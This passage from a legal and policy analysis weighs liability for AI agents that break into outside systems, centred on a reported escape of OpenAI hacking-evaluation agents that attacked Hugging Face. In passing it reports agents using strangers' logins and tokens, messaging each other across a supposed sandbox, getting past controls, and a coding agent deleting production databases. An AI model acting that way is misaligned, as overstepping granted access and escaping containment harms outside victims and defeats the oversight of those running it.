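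The operator's test is ambiguous about who must be reckless. In law, a reckless person is usually one who sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason. MeriTalk's wording describes the agent as reckless, which would again require a court to examine a machine's state of mind. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which suggests that the human must be reckless.

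The difference could decide a case. In the invented example, Dunmore's forecasting agent used a stranger's login to download Tern Weather's archive. The agent may well have been reckless, since it could tell the login wasn't its own. Dunmore had only given it open internet access, which was careless but perhaps not reckless, unless somebody there knew the agent had done this before.

The developer's test is easier to meet. "Had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, and the developer needs reason to know only what the agent can do, not what it is inclined to do. Every leading developer measures its models' hacking ability, so nearly all would meet that part. The dispute would then be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as Ayres and Balkin want. But under the bill, a developer whose safeguards were unreasonable could face criminal penalties, and Murphy has spoken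 of prison for the heads of big AI companies.

When Hawley outlined the plan in late September, he spoke of charging companies that "know" their agents are capable of crimes. The account of the bill as announced also includes the words "or had reason to know." If the draft did change, the change is large, because it would let prosecutors charge a company that never checked whether its agents could commit crimes.

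The bill wasn't law when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on 9 November, and a quick vote looked unlikely. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passed, it couldn't punish anyone for what was done in July, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

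### What a developer could expect, and when

"Reason to know" in the bill, like foreseeability in a negligence claim, depends on the date. Three dates in 2026 matter most.

Before 26 May, a careful developer could expect agents to cheat and to test the limits of their sandbox, since researchers had written about reward hacking for a decade. The developer had less reason to expect them to break into a particular outsider's systems. OpenAI's agents had already flooded RubyGems and tried an exposed Hugging Face token, but nobody outside the company knew whose agents they were, and it isn't clear that anyone inside had noticed. A court can treat a company as knowing what a reasonable check of its records would have found. But the parties would argue about how much checking is reasonable when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

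After 27 June, OpenAI no longer needed to guess, because its responders had found the message board. The best point in the company's favour is that they had traced the agents' activity only to OpenAI's own systems. But the package service had a route to the public internet, and the agents' assignment was hacking. By the time the evaluations restarted on 7 July, a careful developer should have planned for the risk of an attack on an outsider, even if nobody could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face.

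OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which suggests that the warnings came late, but California's position is that the company had earlier warnings of its own. After 21 July, every developer had read about the attack, so other companies can't easily say that the idea never occurred to them. AISI began its tests with open internet access only four days after that date, and it had seen no need to tell agents to leave real people alone. If the agents had caused a serious loss, AISI would have had a harder time defending that choice than it would have a week earlier.

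Each published incident adds to what the next defendant should have known, but only from the day of publication, and mostly for similar cases. One of Claude's break-ins happened in January but became public in August, so Google can't have learned from it before Gemini's break-in in May. The Hugging Face attack came from a hacking test with the safeguards off, and a firm whose agent fills in spreadsheets could have thought the attack irrelevant. That excuse became much weaker in September, when researchers showed that the RubyGems agents had been doing office work.

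Publication can also show that a precaution exists. Once Anthropic had explained that an open connection caused its incidents, any developer could test for one before starting a run. In California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says his legal argument would also cover incidents at other AI companies.

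### How hindsight misleads

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a flood precaution. About three-quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying.

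The same thing could happen with the alert of 27 June. In the invented figures from the earlier negligence example, halting the evaluation costs $2 million and a breach costs outsiders $30 million, so stopping makes sense if the chance of a breach is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. Suppose OpenAI had dealt with 60 port-sweep alerts before and one had led to a breach. The chance would be under 2%, and carrying on would look reasonable. But suppose only four earlier alerts had involved supposedly isolated agents sending each other messages, and one of those had led to a breach. Then the chance would be 25%, and OpenAI should have stopped.

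Both calculations concern the same alert. Hindsight makes a jury more likely to choose the second, because everybody now knows that the messages mattered. The second may still be better, because the responders had found the messages by then and a court wouldn't need hindsight to count them. The court should be more careful with facts that became important only later, such as the token an agent tried in May.

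### What would settle it

Internal messages from 26 May to 7 July would settle most of the factual questions. They could show whether the team that saw agents online told anyone in charge, and what the person who approved the restart had read. The most damaging discovery would be that staff had seen agents using strangers' Hugging Face tokens before July and let the runs continue, which would bring the case much closer to a knowing break-in. If the messages showed only that one team didn't talk to another, the case would be about carelessness.

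Alert records would show how many similar warnings OpenAI received, how many turned out to be harmless and how staff handled them. Without those records, nobody can say which of the two calculations above is closer to the truth. The agents' full instructions also matter, because it would be harder to treat their aims as the company's if the agents were clearly told to stay off other people's systems than if they were told only to succeed.

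A court has to decide whether a company "knowingly" causes access when it sets agents to hack and fails to notice where they go, because no document can settle that. LASST's case could end over standing before any judge reaches the question. Even if the San Francisco trial court ruled on it, the ruling wouldn't bind other courts, so developers would need an appeal decision for an answer they could rely on. Hugging Face could raise the question directly under the CFAA, which generally gives it two years to sue, but its chief executive has said he has no plans to.

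## Second dispute: whether liability makes agents safer

If Hugging Face sued and won, the damages would cover its losses. Senator Hawley expects liability to prevent some break-ins as well. According to MeriTalk, he told the September hearing that if AI companies knew they would have to answer for their agents, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train them.

The argument for liability is that a developer decides how much to spend on sandboxes, monitors and night staff. If outsiders bear the losses when these fail, the developer has a financial reason to spend only enough to protect itself. Liability makes the developer account for outsiders' losses too, and leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the systems. Few legislators in 2025 would have thought to write a rule about shared logins to a package service, but a developer that expected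 to pay for escapes might have checked that login.

Developers could already be sued for negligence in July 2026, and the attack happened anyway. The on-call staff let the evaluation run because they misread an alert, and nobody has shown that they were trying to save money. Hawley's supporters can answer that money affects how many people are on call and how well they are trained. They can also say that the gaps in existing law made it doubtful that OpenAI would ever have to pay.

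### When developers escape the bill

In a hypothetical example, a developer's test has a 2% chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders $50 million, so the expected loss is $1 million. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $500,000, so it is worth buying, and a developer that always had to pay for the harm would buy it.

But suppose that victims trace only 30% of such break-ins to the developer. Its expected liability falls to $300,000, and it saves $200,000 by leaving out the safeguard. Better attribution would give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard once victims traced more than half of the break-ins. A court could also restore the expected liability to $1 million by multiplying the damages by 1/0.3, to about $167 million.

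| Invented case | Share traced | Damages paid | Expected liability | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims trace every break-in | 100% | $50 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Victims trace few | 30% | $50 million | $300,000 | No |
| Attribution improves | 80% | $50 million | $800,000 | Yes |
| Court multiplies damages | 30% | $167 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Court multiplies damages, but the developer has only $50 million | 30% | $50 million | $300,000 | No |

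The multiplier depends on an accurate estimate of the share of break-ins that victims trace. If the court thought the share was 60%, it would set damages of about $83 million, and the developer would only break even on the safeguard. Nobody knows the true share for AI agents, but in medicine it can be tiny. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, compared hospital records with lawsuits in New York and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care had filed a claim.

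American law also makes the multiplier hard to apply. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a merely careless developer wouldn't owe them. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Signed requests and well-kept logs improve attribution without any change to the law of damages, so they are more useful than they may look.

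### Losses too large or too small to claim

A company can't lose more than it has. Anthropic, whose value investors expect to exceed $1 trillion, could easily pay $50 million, but a small contractor might not be able to. Even the largest developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe. A 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion loss is an expected loss of $5 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would count it as $1 billion at most.

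Small losses cause a different problem. If the $50 million falls on a million people at $50 each, hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. They could bring a class action, but in many cases the rule against recovering purely financial losses from a careless stranger would apply.

A state can sue instead, as California has. Critics of such suits often point out that the penalties are small relative to a large company's revenue. The highest of the three penalty totals calculated earlier for the California suit was $88 million, which a company with a hypothetical revenue of $40 billion a year would take in every 19 hours or so. A penalty that small can still influence a company's decision if the expected penalty is more than the precaution costs. Testing for an open internet connection costs almost nothing, so even a modest expected penalty should be enough. Pausing a large training run could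 cost far more than $88 million, and the threat of such a penalty wouldn't persuade a company to do it.

### Slower work, foreign rivals and silence

Opponents of liability argue that it could discourage beneficial work. An agent that finds a flaw in widely used software helps everyone who runs that software, but the agent's developer earns money only from its own customers. A developer that must pay for all the harm its agents cause but receives only part of the benefit may give up work that is worthwhile overall.

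American makers of small aircraft are often cited in this dispute. Their deliveries fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1992, and they blamed lawsuits. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and resumed after Congress limited suits over older aircraft in 1994. Recession and a glut of used planes also hurt sales, so liability was only part of the cause. The makers also faced claims over planes sold decades earlier, whereas an AI developer can stop a test the same day.

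The second objection concerns competition with China. Roll Call reports that Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both raised it at the hearing. An American court can hear a claim against a foreign developer, but the victim may never collect the money, so liability falls mostly on developers that victims can collect from. That is a real disadvantage, but any safety rule has it, including a voluntary one that companies take seriously. When an American developer's agent breaks into an American company, sparing the developer saves the country nothing, because the company that was broken into pays instead.

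A harder objection to answer is that liability may discourage disclosure, since whatever a developer publishes can become evidence against it. At the hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, cited the Hugging Face attack as a case where more openness could help others learn (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

If only the developer knows whose agent committed the hypothetical $50 million break-in, it pays $50 million by owning up. Keeping quiet costs it $15 million on average, because it has a 30% chance of having to pay. Raising the damages to $167 million in every case makes silence more tempting, because owning up then costs the full $167 million and silence costs $50 million on average. The solution is to charge the higher amount only to developers that kept quiet. Owning up and silence then both cost $50 million on average, and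 any extra penalty for concealment makes owning up cheaper. Before the test, the developer still faces an expected bill of $1 million, so it buys the safeguard.

Some American regulators are already more lenient with those who report themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Pilots who report an inadvertent mistake within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. Neither scheme takes away a victim's right to compensation, and a scheme for AI agents shouldn't either. It would also need to treat developers as knowing about any breach that a reasonable search would have found, because otherwise they would be better off not looking.

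So far the lawsuits haven't stopped OpenAI from publishing reports. LASST had already sued when the company published the October report that California now cites against it. The next report will be a better test.

### Cars, coal mines and small aircraft

Studies of other industries show that liability can change behaviour, sometimes for the worse. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998. Deaths rose by several per cent in states that had adopted no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits between drivers, though other researchers have found no clear effect.

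The evidence on employers' liability is also mixed. Moore and Viscusi estimated in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990) that deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher if American employers didn't have to insure their workers against injury. But Fishback found in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) that deaths in coal mines rose when states made employers pay more often. Mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay than to supervise men scattered underground.

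In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok studied the 1994 law that exempts aircraft makers from most suits once a small plane is 18 years old. Accidents became less likely as planes passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect the maker to pay.

The operator is in the pilot's position because it has control over the agent, which an outsider such as Hugging Face lacks. If the developer always pays, an operator such as Dunmore has less reason to restrict its forecasting agent, which is an argument for giving operators a share of the responsibility.

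The studies of cars and workplaces are only a loose guide to AI agents. Car and workplace accidents number in the thousands, and the victim can nearly always identify the driver or employer. Known break-ins by agents are few, and victims often can't tell whose agent it was, so liability may improve safety less. But drivers have a reason to be careful whatever the law says, because their own lives are at risk. Developers running a test have no such personal reason, so liability could matter more to them.

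### What insurers cover and could demand

Insurance need not weaken these incentives, even though someone else pays, because an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to inspect its customer. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on malpractice claims, and some insurers charged less to doctors who used better monitoring equipment. Deaths under anaesthesia fell sharply, although the equipment would probably have spread anyway.

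The insurance market for AI agents is moving in two directions. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that the broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers don't have to use it. But Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026.

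That figure may exaggerate the change for victims of a break-in. It counts filings, and one insurer can file in many states. General liability policies also usually don't treat data as property, so many would not have paid for stolen files even before the exclusions.

Cyber insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, but often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for unauthorised intruders, so they might not cover damage done by an agent using a valid credential. In April, a coding agent used one to delete the production databases of a company called PocketOS.

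Small operators may soon have a better option in a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell from 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. It is meant to cover outsiders' claims when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Buyers would still need to check which model a policy covers. Bloomberg Law found that some policies cover only a model named in advance and used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which could exclude most AI agents.

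The largest risks may be uninsurable. aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that an executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

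Anthropic also concedes that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Even so, the filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers take liability seriously, though not that the company has spent more on safeguards as a result.

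An insurer could require a connection test before each run, separate credentials for each agent, logs stored where agents can't reach them, and someone on call who can stop a run. It could enforce these terms before any victim had to trace harm to its source. But an insurer with $500,000 at stake in a $50 million loss won't pay engineers to inspect a laboratory, and it has little claims history for judging which precautions work. Unless the law requires a large minimum amount of cover, a developer that dislikes the terms can go uninsured.

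### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

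Outsiders needed this promise in July, and the companies made it without waiting years for a court or legislature. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose how strictly to examine itself. Krishnan reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies bound only morally could back out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might provide some enforcement, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. It would easily catch a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but it would find it much harder to catch one that called its weak controls "robust".

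The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Supporters of voluntary standards may therefore need Congress to permit the cooperation, but Hawley opposes any antitrust exemption.

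### California's rules for auditors

California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 has a state agency designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, stay independent of the companies they examine and report any deficiencies. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with California law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

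Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version might have given certified developers more protection, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

The compromise seems sensible, because a developer that passes an audit can still be careless later. But it makes audits most attractive to companies that expect to pass. A report of a serious, unfixed hole would help a victim's case, so a company with doubts about its sandbox may prefer not to be audited. The incentive to get an audit also depends on liability, since evidence of care is of little use to a developer that doesn't expect a lawsuit.

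Newsom has since ordered faster work on both laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that his order also asked for advice by 16 November on placing verification organisations inside AI companies and on extending incident reports to cover loss of control. The second change could close a gap in California's reporting rules, which leave out most break-ins that injure no one.

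### Standards set in advance

A mandatory standard could require every developer to test for outside connections before a run and to keep its logs for a year. An inspector can find an open connection before anyone comes to harm, so the standard works even if victims trace few break-ins. The standard also applies to a contractor too poor to pay damages. Steven Shavell made both arguments for regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He added that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do, which favours liability, and he concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation.

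The escape of 20 September shows why a standard alone isn't enough: the agent got past controls that a standard might well have accepted. If compliance were a complete defence, an outsider hurt by such an escape would have no claim. A developer that stayed liable despite complying would have a reason to look for weaknesses in its controls that the standard missed.

| Approach | What it requires of a developer | Who enforces it |
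|---|---|---|
| Liability | Payment for harm, usually only if the developer was careless | Victims and state attorneys general, through the courts |
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | The company's own board; perhaps the FTC, if the company deceives the public |
| SB 813 | Nothing | A state agency, which can suspend or end an auditor's designation |
| AB 1405 | Nothing; auditors must register and stay independent | A state agency, which can remove auditors and refer cases to the attorney general |
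| Mandatory standard | Whatever precautions the law lists | A regulator, if the law gives it inspectors and penalties |

Illinois already requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes risk management and independent evaluation. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked Congress to go further by requiring evaluators inside the companies during development.

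### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful missing figure is the share of break-ins that victims can trace. Outside assessors could measure it by asking the victim in each confirmed case in developers' logs whether it had noticed the break-in and knew whose agent was responsible. India's cybersecurity agency has already found that none of the Indian organisations broken into had noticed. If the share is that low elsewhere, larger damages awards will do little to make agents safer until victims can trace more of the break-ins.

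Testing Hawley's prediction would take longer. If his bill passes, or a California appeal court holds developers liable, researchers could compare escapes per thousand runs before and after the change. Developers would have to count escapes the same way throughout. Researchers would also need a comparison with developers the law doesn't cover, because sandboxes and models will have changed in the meantime.

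The effect on disclosure should appear sooner. Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic could compare the incidents they find with those the companies publish. If the published share fell as lawsuits multiplied, that would support the opponents' warning and strengthen the case for lighter penalties for developers that disclose incidents. The argument about foreign rivals would become more convincing if developers began moving their riskiest tests abroad.
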